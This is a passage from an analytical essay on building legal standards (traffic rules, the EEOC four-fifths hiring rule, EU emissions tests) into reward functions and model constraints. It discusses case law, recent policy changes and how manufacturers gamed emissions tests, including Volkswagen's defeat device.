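Later work has changed this less than one might expect. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that most systems still had no explicit layer for checking traffic rules, so it was uncertain whether their manoeuvres were legal. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), passengers can ask the car to drive fast, and the reward function includes the speed limit and efficient driving as terms in the same sum. The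 designers chose the values of the speed-limit term to "strongly discourage" speeding, but the penalty does not rule it out.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) comes closer to the legal form. In its example of an automated taxi, the speed limit is a norm that forbids speeding in any context. Huang and colleagues also mention that a planner could enforce the limit simply by discarding every path that exceeds it. They didn't test this hard constraint because they considered speed limits too easy to need their method.

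### Crossing a solid line

Strict enforcement also has problems. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and a solid line separates that lane from oncoming traffic, a car that may never cross the line has to wait until somebody moves the van. Penalizing the car for making no progress can lead to a worse outcome. Abouelazm and colleagues, drawing on Knox's work, warn that an agent might choose to crash into an obstacle because the penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for a collision.

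Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, built 1,000 simulated scenes of this kind. They say German law generally forbids drivers to cross a solid line but allows it in certain situations, such as when something blocks the lane. For the exception, they cite a driving-licence website rather than the regulation itself, so an auditor would have to find the legal basis independently.

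On roads with double white lines, Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code allows a driver to cross a solid line, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. These exceptions do not cover overtaking a tractor moving at 10 mph.

In Bogdoll and colleagues' reward, the car loses points for each metre it travels outside its lane or off the road. Each rule has a coefficient, normally 1. When the car approaches an obstacle, the coefficients for staying in the lane and staying on the road fall to 0.1, while the one for avoiding collisions stays at 1. The car gets 60 points for finishing the route in the correct lane and 10 for finishing in the wrong place.

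The agent learned best when it planned whole paths instead of controlling the steering directly. The lower coefficients further improved the path-planning agent's performance, though it still failed in some scenes, usually because it returned to its lane too early. The lower coefficients made no clear difference to an agent that steered directly.

Even the ordinary penalty probably never prohibited crossing into the other lane. Suppose the car has to spend 30 metres there, and the scaling constant for the lane rule, which Bogdoll and colleagues don't report, is 1. The agent then loses 30 points at the normal rate and 3 at the reduced one. A successful finish earns 60, so crossing is worthwhile at either rate. The exception lowers the penalty, so the agent presumably discovers crossing sooner, but it doesn't make an unlawful act lawful.

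The reduced penalty is also too broad and too simple. A driver who may cross a line to pass a van has no general permission to drive on the pavement, but the reward lowers the penalty for leaving the road too. The reduction applies when an obstacle is present, which the simulator reports directly to the program. A real car would have to recognise the obstacle, and in Britain it would also have to check whether it was a stationary vehicle or a slow tractor and whether the road ahead was clear.

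Huang and colleagues' treatment of cars that cut in is closer to how the law works. The conditions under which a driver must keep a distance are part of the rule, so a driver who uses the exception does not break the rule and is not penalized. A designer could do the same for solid lines by forbidding the car to cross them unless each legal condition holds. This takes more work, and somebody still has to decide what "necessary" means, but the prohibition stays in force in every other case.

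### Different rules in different places

Traffic rules vary more between places than comfort standards do. The table compares the rules for three situations in the StVO, the Highway Code, and California's Vehicle Code and driver's handbook. "Inside" means the right in Germany and California and the left in Britain.

| Situation | Germany | Great Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking on the inside of a motorway | Forbidden, except in queues or slow traffic | Advised against, except in congested traffic | Allowed if safe, where there are two or more lanes in the same direction |
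| Gap at 90 km/h | Enough to stop; the common rule of thumb gives 45 m | At least two seconds, or 50 m | Three seconds, or 75 m |
| Passing a stopped school bus | At walking pace if its hazard lights are on | Slowly and carefully, with no duty to stop | Stop while its red lights flash, with an exception for oncoming traffic on divided or multi-lane roads |

A car's location usually determines which rules apply, whereas for a chatbot even the choice of jurisdiction is open. The car's designer still has to decide how to make it follow those rules.

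One option is to train a separate system for each territory. The claim to democratic legitimacy is then strongest, because the system follows the residents' own rules on their roads. But each territory needs its own rewards, training and tests. Knox and colleagues point out that a designer would need an encoding of each region's driving laws and penalties, which is hard to obtain. A company would probably train a system for California long before Luxembourg, and a small territory might get a system trained on its neighbour's rules. Each amendment to the law would also require more training.

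A designer could instead apply the strictest rule everywhere. A three-second gap would satisfy all three authorities in the table, and one system would be cheaper to build and audit. But German drivers would share the road with cars following a Californian recommendation that no German body had adopted, and longer gaps would leave less room for other traffic. Stopping for a school bus in Germany might surprise a driver behind who expected the car to pass slowly. Some rules also have no strictest version, such as driving on the left in Britain and on the right in Germany.

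The car could also switch rules as it crosses a border. Knox and colleagues suggest including the local context in what the system observes, so one reward function could cover many regions. Huang and colleagues designed their critics as modules that a planner can combine, so one country's critics could be swapped for another's. Switching preserves each territory's authority over its own roads, and an amendment could take effect through an update. But the company that maintains the database of rules interprets every traffic code and decides when an amendment reaches the cars. Voters have no direct say over that company, and they may not notice if its rules are six months out of date.

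None of these approaches determines the weights. Knox and colleagues note that values and driving culture also differ between regions, so two countries with the same speed limits might want different balances between caution and speed.

### Laws for automated drivers

The UK is now writing a standard for automated vehicles themselves. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can travel autonomously "safely and legally", according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, which will guide the transport secretary in authorising vehicles and assessing their performance every year. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

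National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* lists the ten draft principles. The first is to follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. Another is to improve road safety for everybody without disproportionately increasing risk to any group. The last is to take account of the territory where the vehicle operates, so companies that compare their cars with human drivers should use data that represent Great Britain.

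The government consulted the public on the draft from 17 June to 9 September 2026 and told people they did not need technical expertise to respond. In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that the Department for Transport would analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the Act to be fully implemented in the second half of 2027.

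This process is much more democratic than RTCA's approval of ACAS X, since Parliament required the standard and will vote on it, and the public could comment on it. Both concern the machines themselves, but the principles describe behaviour without numerical targets, so nobody can copy them into a reward. A company will have to show that its vehicle behaves acceptably, much as the designers of ACAS X did. The company may use penalties in training if the finished car stays within the law.

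How strictly the government will judge that behaviour is still undecided. techUK, which represents technology companies, wants the government to apply the principles flexibly and judge classes of behaviour in context. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne say their law firm asked for stronger wording that would require vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, instead of only seeking to minimise it. The firm also wants vehicles that can adapt to other countries' road laws.

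In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after receiving reports of traffic violations. Cars using the company's Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver must supervise, had reportedly run red lights and entered opposing lanes.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 of its robotaxis because they could pass stopped school buses illegally. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo said it had updated the software to prevent them. These events don't establish that a reward function was at fault. But a recall treats unlawful driving as a defect that the company has to remove, whereas under a fine Waymo could have paid for each violation without changing the software.

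## The four-fifths hiring rule as a legal defence

American hiring software is a good test of the claim of legal defensibility because its developers have long treated one official number, four-fifths (0.8), as the legal limit on bias.

The four-fifths figure appears in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC enforces the law against job discrimination. The rule compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants that an employer selects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

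### A signal for investigators

Adverse impact matters because of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII covers practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then justify the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant may still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

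The four-fifths rule helps only with the first of these steps. *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces it to a panel of 32 professionals that a California commission assembled in 1971. According to a course outline from Portland State University, the panel suggested a simple ratio because many of the people enforcing the rules might not understand a statistical test. Daniel Biddle's handbook *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2006) adds that 80% was a compromise between one group that wanted 70% and another that wanted 90%.

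The federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule when they replaced two competing sets of guidelines with one, as the EEOC explained in its adoption notice. The Guidelines treat a selection procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it, but they don't make the ratio the final test of adverse impact. Agencies may find adverse impact when the ratio is above 0.8 if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a ratio below 0.8 if the numbers are too small to be reliable.

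Suppose an employer selects 600 of 1,000 men and 490 of 1,000 women. The rates are 60% and 49%, and the ratio is 0.49 ÷ 0.60 = 0.82, which passes. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician would pool the two groups, which gives an overall rate of 54.5%, and calculate the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large:

√(0.545 × 0.455 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0223

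The actual difference is 0.11, or about 4.9 standard errors. If the employer treated men and women alike, a gap this large would occur less than once in a million. If a small firm selects six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. But the difference is only 0.9 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

Courts generally prefer the statistical test. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to doubt that the gap arose by chance. The employer with the 0.82 ratio would therefore still have to explain the difference in its hiring rates.

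### How the signal became a constraint

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, describe how computer scientists turned the investigators' signal into a definition. An important step was a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, in which a dataset has disparate impact if

Pr(yes | minority) ÷ Pr(yes | majority) ≤ 0.8

Here Pr(yes | minority) is the probability that a member of the minority gets the favourable decision. This formula resembles the official rule but leaves out the employer's chance to justify the practice. It also covers any yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and compares only two groups.

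The formula also compares the minority with the majority, whereas the Guidelines compare every group with the most successful one. If most applicants were women and a firm selected 50% of them but 80% of the men, the Guidelines would give a ratio of 0.625 for women, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The formula would divide the men's rate by the women's and get 1.6, which passes. Watkins and colleagues also point out that the result depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. In the earlier example, the employer rejected 400 men and 510 women, a ratio of 0.78.

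Developers then built the threshold into software that measures bias in models. Six of the seven tools that Watkins and colleagues surveyed in February 2022 suggested it. The documentation for Audit-AI, a tool from the hiring company pymetrics, called 0.8 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas, another tool, used a range of 0.8 to 1.25 for other measures too, such as false positive rates. IBM used the threshold in a tutorial on medical spending, where employment law does not apply.

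Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception, as its developers suggested no threshold and warned against carrying measures from one field to another. But a data scientist who found no number there took 0.8 from IBM's tool instead. Watkins and colleagues put total downloads at more than 600,000. Over half were of Fairlearn, so the total overstates how many people received the threshold with their software.

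A developer can use such a tool just to check a finished model, but several of the tools also include Feldman and colleagues' method for altering a dataset until it passes. In *Fairness Constraints* (2017), Zafar, Valera and colleagues trained models to be as accurate as possible within a limit on unfairness, and judged the results by a general version of the four-fifths rule. These models learn from past examples rather than by trial and error, but the limit works much like a limit in a reward function.

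Pymetrics applied the rule in commercial hiring. As Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), the company trained models on how an employer's existing staff performed in computer games. It tested the models for adverse impact and released only those that met the four-fifths rule. Outside researchers examined the software and broadly confirmed this, though pymetrics paid for the audit and its employees co-wrote the paper.

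Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, are especially concerned about this shift from auditing past decisions to optimising future ones. In an invented example, the most accurate model for a job selects 60% of one group and 42% of another, a ratio of 0.70. If the designer requires a ratio of 0.8, training might raise the second rate to 48% and stop there, much as the building controllers let rooms warm to the top of the comfort band. Training could also meet the requirement by lowering the first rate to 52.5%, without selecting any more people from the second group.

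Either way, the model leaves no margin above four-fifths. With rates of 60% and 48%, chance alone would usually put the ratio between 0.73 and 0.87 in the next batch of 1,000 applicants from each group, so the employer would fall below four-fifths about half the time. An investigator who found a ratio of exactly 0.80 would learn that the constraint had worked, but very little about whether the model treated people fairly.

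### Why a good ratio may not help in court

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), employees of a state welfare department had to pass a written exam to be considered for promotion to supervisor. Of 259 white candidates, 206 passed, compared with 26 of 48 black candidates, so the black pass rate was 0.68 times the white rate. The state then promoted 35 white and 11 black candidates. Black candidates were therefore promoted at a higher rate, 23% against 14%, and Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" answered the complaint about the exam.

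The Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) gave the state some official support, because under them agencies normally leave the separate steps of a selection process alone if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. The Supreme Court still rejected the defence by five votes to four. It reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and someone wrongly excluded by the exam gains nothing when the employer promotes another member of the same group. The agencies' policy covered only which cases they chose to pursue. A hiring company that constrains its final shortlist could lose for the same reason if its earlier CV filter screens out one group without a good reason.

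Changing selections to improve the ratio can also break the law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of firefighter promotion exams because black and Hispanic candidates had passed at less than 60% of the white rate. The Supreme Court, again by five to four, held that this was intentional discrimination. The city needed strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case, and a ratio below four-fifths was not enough.

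Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to use different pass marks for different races or sexes, so they may not reach the 0.8 ratio by lowering a model's pass mark for one group. But the Court in *Ricci* left employers free to consider fairness while designing a test. A company that compares models before anyone applies is therefore probably at less legal risk than one that adjusts the results afterwards.

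A vendor's good figures don't automatically protect an employer. The EEOC advised in May 2023 that the Guidelines covered AI hiring tools, which may have encouraged developers to use 0.8. But according to Mondaq's *EEOC Releases New AI Guidance For Employers* (2023), the agency also held employers responsible for the tools they buy and told them not to rely on a vendor's own predictions of adverse impact.

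### Compliance in negligence and product cases

American courts take a similar view of compliance in accident cases. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither had a working radio, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Since the case concerned custom rather than regulation, it applies most directly to consensus standards, which often record what an industry already does.

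For official rules, the usual references are the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that the American Law Institute publishes and many courts follow. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a person who obeyed a statute or regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more. Under the *Restatement* on product liability (1998), courts should consider compliance when deciding whether a design is defective, but compliance does not settle the question. If an automated car kept California's three-second gap on sheet ice and hit the car in front, its designer could cite the state handbook, and the injured driver could reply that any careful designer would have set a longer gap.

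In exceptional cases, official approval does block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst as a doctor used it to open a patient's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the device premarket approval, which involves its most demanding review. Federal law forbids states to impose safety requirements on such a device that differ from or add to the FDA's. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that a verdict against the design would amount to such a requirement. Patients can still sue a maker that departed from what the FDA approved.

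The Court had ruled differently in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), where a pacemaker had reached the market because it was substantially equivalent to an older one. The FDA spent about 20 hours on that kind of review, compared with about 1,200 on a premarket approval. Makers got stronger protection when the agency had examined the safety of the particular device.

An examination is not a sufficient defence without a statute that displaces state law. The FAA examines aircraft equipment closely, as it did ACAS X. But in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a case about an FAA-certified aircraft engine, a federal appeals court held that federal aviation law did not generally displace state product-liability claims. A designer who copies a published number into a reward function usually has neither the examination nor the statute.

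### What California offers AI developers

California came close to giving AI developers a real legal defence. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813 would originally have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the first version as civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. By May 2025, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. That version was closer to the EU's presumption of conformity. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker text on 9 September 2026.

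| Version of SB 813 | What the developer could cite | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification of the model | A complete defence |
| May 2025 | Certification of the model | The court presumes reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise |
| Signed September 2026 | An audit under a standard identified under the law | "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Under the final text, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the state designates expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, and developers choose whether to hire one. No one certifies a model, and the state must publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. A developer does not become liable merely by failing to follow a standard under the law.

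Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the clause's exact meaning unclear. The clause makes the fact of an audit relevant whatever the auditor found, so it could also help a claimant. If the developer ignored a fault that the auditor reported, the audit report could count against the developer, much as a reward report could.

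SB 813 gives developers roughly what the Restatements already gave anyone who complied with a regulation. For now it gives them less, because the state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for designating auditors.

### A new government withdraws the standard

The four-fifths rule lasted through seven presidencies with little change. Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC has since stopped pursuing such claims.

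On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026), the office argued that holding employers liable for unequal results, regardless of intent, pushes them to make decisions based on race or sex. A model with a 0.8 constraint is a fairly clear example of what the office objects to, because its designer has to measure the race or sex of the people selected and adjust the model in response.

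Other agencies acted on the opinion within weeks. The OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations in July, and the Department of Labor rescinded the version for federal contractors, effective 26 October. The EEOC's version, which matters most to private employers, has lasted longer. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October the agency sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts. The EEOC planned to finish the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. Until the rule appears in the Federal Register and takes effect, the 1978 text formally remains in place.

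A separate proposal would end the duty under the Guidelines to keep data that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. This could matter more to auditors than losing the four-fifths threshold. They could still compare selection rates without the threshold, but if the company had no such data, nobody outside it could check the result, and the company might not be able to either.

None of this changes Title VII, which only Congress can amend. Private claimants and state regulators can still bring disparate-impact cases. In May 2025, a month after the executive order, a federal judge in California allowed applicants over 40 to pursue an age-discrimination claim together against Workday, whose software screens job applications. That July, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims including that it had failed to test its AI lending model for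 disparate impact. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, let a court consider the quality and scope of an employer's bias testing. New York City requires employers to publish selection ratios for automated hiring tools but does not set a minimum ratio.

Withdrawing a standard can also turn evidence of compliance against a company. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) points out that the statistics once used to show disparate impact can now support a claim of intentional discrimination, which the EEOC has made its priority. A 0.8 constraint that a company could have presented as a sign of care in 2023 might help a rejected applicant argue in 2026 that the company took race into account.

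Under Title VII, an employer can defend itself by proving that it followed a written EEOC interpretation in good faith, even if the agency later withdrew it. The EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action supported that defence for almost 50 years. The agency rescinded them effective 6 July 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer rely on them. The four-fifths rule probably never offered comparable protection, because it describes only what agencies will "generally" treat as evidence and leaves them free to judge a particular case differently.

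### Should the reward change with the administration?

The argument from democratic authority gives designers a reason to drop the 0.8 threshold after the agencies withdraw it, since Trump campaigned against diversity policies before he won the 2024 election. A designer who keeps the threshold can no longer claim to be deferring to the agencies, because deference means following officials even when one disagrees with them. The threshold is then the designer's own choice.

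But Congress has a better claim to democratic authority than an agency or a Justice Department office, and it has left disparate-impact liability in the statute. An administration that wants a different law can ask Congress for one. A president can reverse an enforcement policy in a day, so a model that followed each change might treat equally qualified applicants differently depending on the year they applied. The employer would still face private claims over decisions that the current EEOC would ignore.

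The second answer is a stronger defence of the legal duty than of the 0.8 threshold. Under Title VII, employers must justify practices that exclude one group more than another, and that duty remained after the government changed. The threshold was an agency's shortcut for deciding which employers to investigate, and it has little official standing once the agency stops using it. A designer could drop the constraint and still test for significant differences, look for less discriminatory models and record why each selection criterion matters for the job. Title VII contains no figure to replace 0.8, so the designer would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate and explain that choice in court.

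## Vehicle emissions tests under pressure from manufacturers

People have tracked the gap between official and real-world car emissions for over twenty years, but nobody has tracked for that long how far hiring models' selection ratios drift from fair treatment. Laboratories give every new European car model an official fuel figure, and drivers have recorded what their cars burn on the road. Comparing the two shows how well an official test remains reliable when capable people work hard to score well on it.

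Those people were engineers and managers at car companies, not learning systems. They knew what the test was for, and they risked fines and prison if they broke the law. So the record is evidence of the behavior a fixed test encourages, but only indirect evidence of what a trained controller would do.

### The old laboratory cycle

A car emits carbon dioxide (CO2) in proportion to the fuel it burns, so one test can measure both CO2 emissions and fuel consumption. Until 2017, Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which regulators last amended in the 1990s. A technician put the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and drove it through a fixed sequence of speeds for just under 20 minutes. The sequence repeated the same gentle town driving four times, then moved to a faster stretch that briefly reached 120 km/h.

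Regulators had good reason to publish the trace and the other test conditions. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that a standard, public procedure lets an independent party carry out the test fairly. However, a manufacturer can also learn from it exactly what to prepare for.

The rules also kept the air conditioning off throughout the test and let the driver stray from the speed trace by up to 2 km/h. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so a car held at 118 km/h instead of 120 meets about 3% less of it. The authority accepted the manufacturer's declared CO2 figure if the measured one was no more than 4% higher, so a car measured at 135 grams per kilometre could be sold as a 130-gram car.

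The rollers also had to simulate the air drag and tyre friction a car meets on a real road. Manufacturers measured these road-load values themselves and submitted them. Independent organisations that repeated the measurements got higher values.

### Paper gains and road gains

In 2009, the EU adopted a limit of 130 g/km on the average CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, to become fully binding in 2015. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, calculates that a manufacturer still at the 2007 average of 146 g/km would have owed €1,280 for every car it sold. Every manufacturer reached the target by 2014.

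The limit was a compromise between Germany, whose firms build heavier cars and which wanted the target to rise with weight, and France and Italy, which wanted a flat target. Under the formula they agreed on, each extra 100 kg raised a car's target by 4.6 g/km. An average SUV of 1,650 kg therefore had a target of about 143 g/km, and a compact car of 1,250 kg had a target of about 124 g/km.

*From Laboratory to Road* (2019), by Tietge, Díaz and colleagues at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, and its Dutch partner TNO, combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Cars emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the official test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Official emissions fell by 30% over the period, from 170 to 119 g/km, but real emissions fell by only about 10%.

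Tietge and colleagues cite one study that attributes more than half of the gap to tolerances and flexibilities during laboratory testing, and another that attributes more than a third to the road-load values. The two estimates may overlap. Newer equipment explains some of the rest. Air conditioning and entertainment systems use energy on the road but not in the test, and stop-start systems, which switch off the engine when the car stops, save more in the laboratory than in traffic. Changes in how people drive do not explain the gap's growth. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer launched a redesigned model, which suggests that engineers were designing with the test in mind.

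Reynaert used estimates of on-road fuel use to study how cars changed after the EU announced the standard. Their official emissions figures improved about twice as fast as before, but only 30% of the extra improvement was measurable on the road. Reynaert attributes the other 70% to gaming, meaning anything that improves the official figure without improving the car's real emissions. That definition covers both lawful and unlawful methods, so the 70% is not an estimate of lawful exploitation alone.

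In Reynaert's simulation of the whole market, the standard cut real emissions by 5%, against a target of 18%. A flat limit without the weight formula would have cut them by 11%. The formula, a compromise between governments, therefore caused much of the shortfall, independently of anything engineers did in the laboratory.

Gaming the tests did not necessarily leave car buyers worse off, although Tietge and colleagues estimate the unexpected fuel cost at about €400 a year for an average driver. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, conclude from simulations that buyers gained overall, even when they believed the misleading ratings, because manufacturers passed much of the saving on in lower prices. Gaming still harmed the climate, which the emissions limit was meant to protect. It also hurt manufacturers that reported realistic figures, because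 rivals with flattering figures could meet the same target more cheaply.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Volkswagen's fraud concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), air pollutants that harm the lungs. Diesel engines produce a lot of NOx, and reducing it has drawbacks. For example, feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the particle filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, although American rules required 120,000.

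The engine's control software used the time since the start and the distance travelled, among other signals, to detect whether the car was being tested. In the American city test, a car covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds, speeding up and slowing down at set moments, a pattern that hardly any real journey matches. If the trip didn't match a test, the software switched off some emission controls, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

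Lawyers use the term "defeat device" for a mechanism that keeps a car within emissions limits during a test but not in normal driving. Contag and colleagues found potential defeat devices in 406 of the 926 versions of engine software they analysed, and others in a Fiat model that used a simple timer. They consider such software nearly impossible to discover in a laboratory because the car meets the limits throughout the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

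On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests. Scientific American reported that within days the company admitted the software was in 11 million diesel cars worldwide. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, in addition to a much larger settlement to buy back or repair cars.

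German courts took longer to deal with the managers. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence in 2023. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison. Some litigation continues. ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 a court in Celle declared Volkswagen's 2021 settlement with Stadler invalid, although most shareholders had voted for it.

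### What the official score can reveal

The manufacturers responded to the limits in three ways, and all of them produced acceptable scores.

| Response | Example | Official result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | More efficient engines | Better | Better |
| Lawful exploitation of the test | Using every tolerance, choosing favourable road-load values | Better | Little or no change |
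| Detection of the test | Volkswagen's software | Pass | Up to 40 times the limit |

Three cars may each score 130 g/km for different reasons. One may have a better engine, another may have been better prepared for the test, and the third may contain software that detected the test rollers. An auditor who has only the official score can confirm that each car met the stated limit, but cannot tell which reason applies to which car.

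Older scores don't help much, because a sudden improvement after a redesign could come from a better engine or from better preparation for the test. The auditor needs fuel records from the road, or a second set of road-load measurements, to find lawful exploitation. Finding test detection requires changing the test without warning or reading the software, as Contag and colleagues did.

Courts have also struggled to distinguish exploiting a test from detecting it. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. A University of Michigan article reports that about 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, with average emissions more than six times the standard. Most of these manufacturers did not hide what their software did and claimed a legal exemption, since the rules let a car reduce its emission controls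 in some conditions, for instance to protect the engine.

EU law defines a defeat device as any part of the design that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and makes the emission controls less effective in normal use. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that this definition covered Volkswagen software that kept NOx within the limit only between 15 and 33 °C. Laboratories ran the official test between 20 and 30 °C, within that range, but much of Europe is colder than 15 °C for half the year.

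The High Court in London has since read the same definition more narrowly. Cockerill (2026) calls the definition less than helpful. The case covers about 1.6 million claims against 13 groups of manufacturers, and the trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Medes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and the Peugeot-Citroën group. The claimants argued that a car's emissions should barely differ between the test and the road. According to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026), the judge rejected this and required proof that the manufacturer meant the car to behave differently when it detected the test.

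Leigh Day (2026), a law firm representing claimants, reports that only three of the 20 vehicles failed. One was a Mercedes with a device that responded to coolant temperature. The other 17 may also have polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, but under this reading that does not make them unlawful. Appeals are likely. For now, the same software could be a defeat device in Germany and lawful in Britain, although both countries started from the same text.

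### Hardening the test

Supporters of official standards can reply that officials can improve a standard that people have learned to beat. Europe improved its tests in three main ways.

The EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a longer and faster speed trace and tighter rules on road-load values. The WLTP applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2018. Cars are still tested on rollers and still follow a published speed trace.

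On-road tests for NOx began in the same period, and most new cars had to pass one by September 2019. A technician drives the car in traffic with measuring equipment attached, so the software has no fixed trace to match. The rules still set bounds on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car can emit more outside them. Regulators also let diesel cars emit more on the road than the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, at first 2.1 times as much (168 milligrams) and later 1.43 times (about 114). A car's official CO2 figure still comes from the laboratory.

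Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records their total fuel use and distance travelled. Workshops read the meters during servicing, and some manufacturers collect the data wirelessly. A national authority must check official CO2 values by testing cars already in use, according to the European Commission.

The new laboratory cycle at first greatly narrowed the gap between real and official CO2 emissions. For cars registered in Germany in 2018, the ICCT found a gap of 33% for those with NEDC ratings and 8% for those with WLTP ratings. The gap then began to grow again. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, measured it using the fuel meters of nearly 8 million cars.

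| Type of car | Registered in 2021 | Registered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol, including ordinary hybrids | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| Diesel, including ordinary hybrids | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| Petrol plug-in hybrid | 257% | 387% |
| Diesel plug-in hybrid | 370% | 736% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 8%, which comes from fuel logs that German drivers, mostly private owners, uploaded to a website. The meters also cover company cars. In the website's logs, the gap for 2021 to 2023 is 11 to 12%. The meters cover only about one in eight new cars for 2023, so the latest increase in the gap is less certain than its overall level.

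### Why plug-in hybrids are so far off

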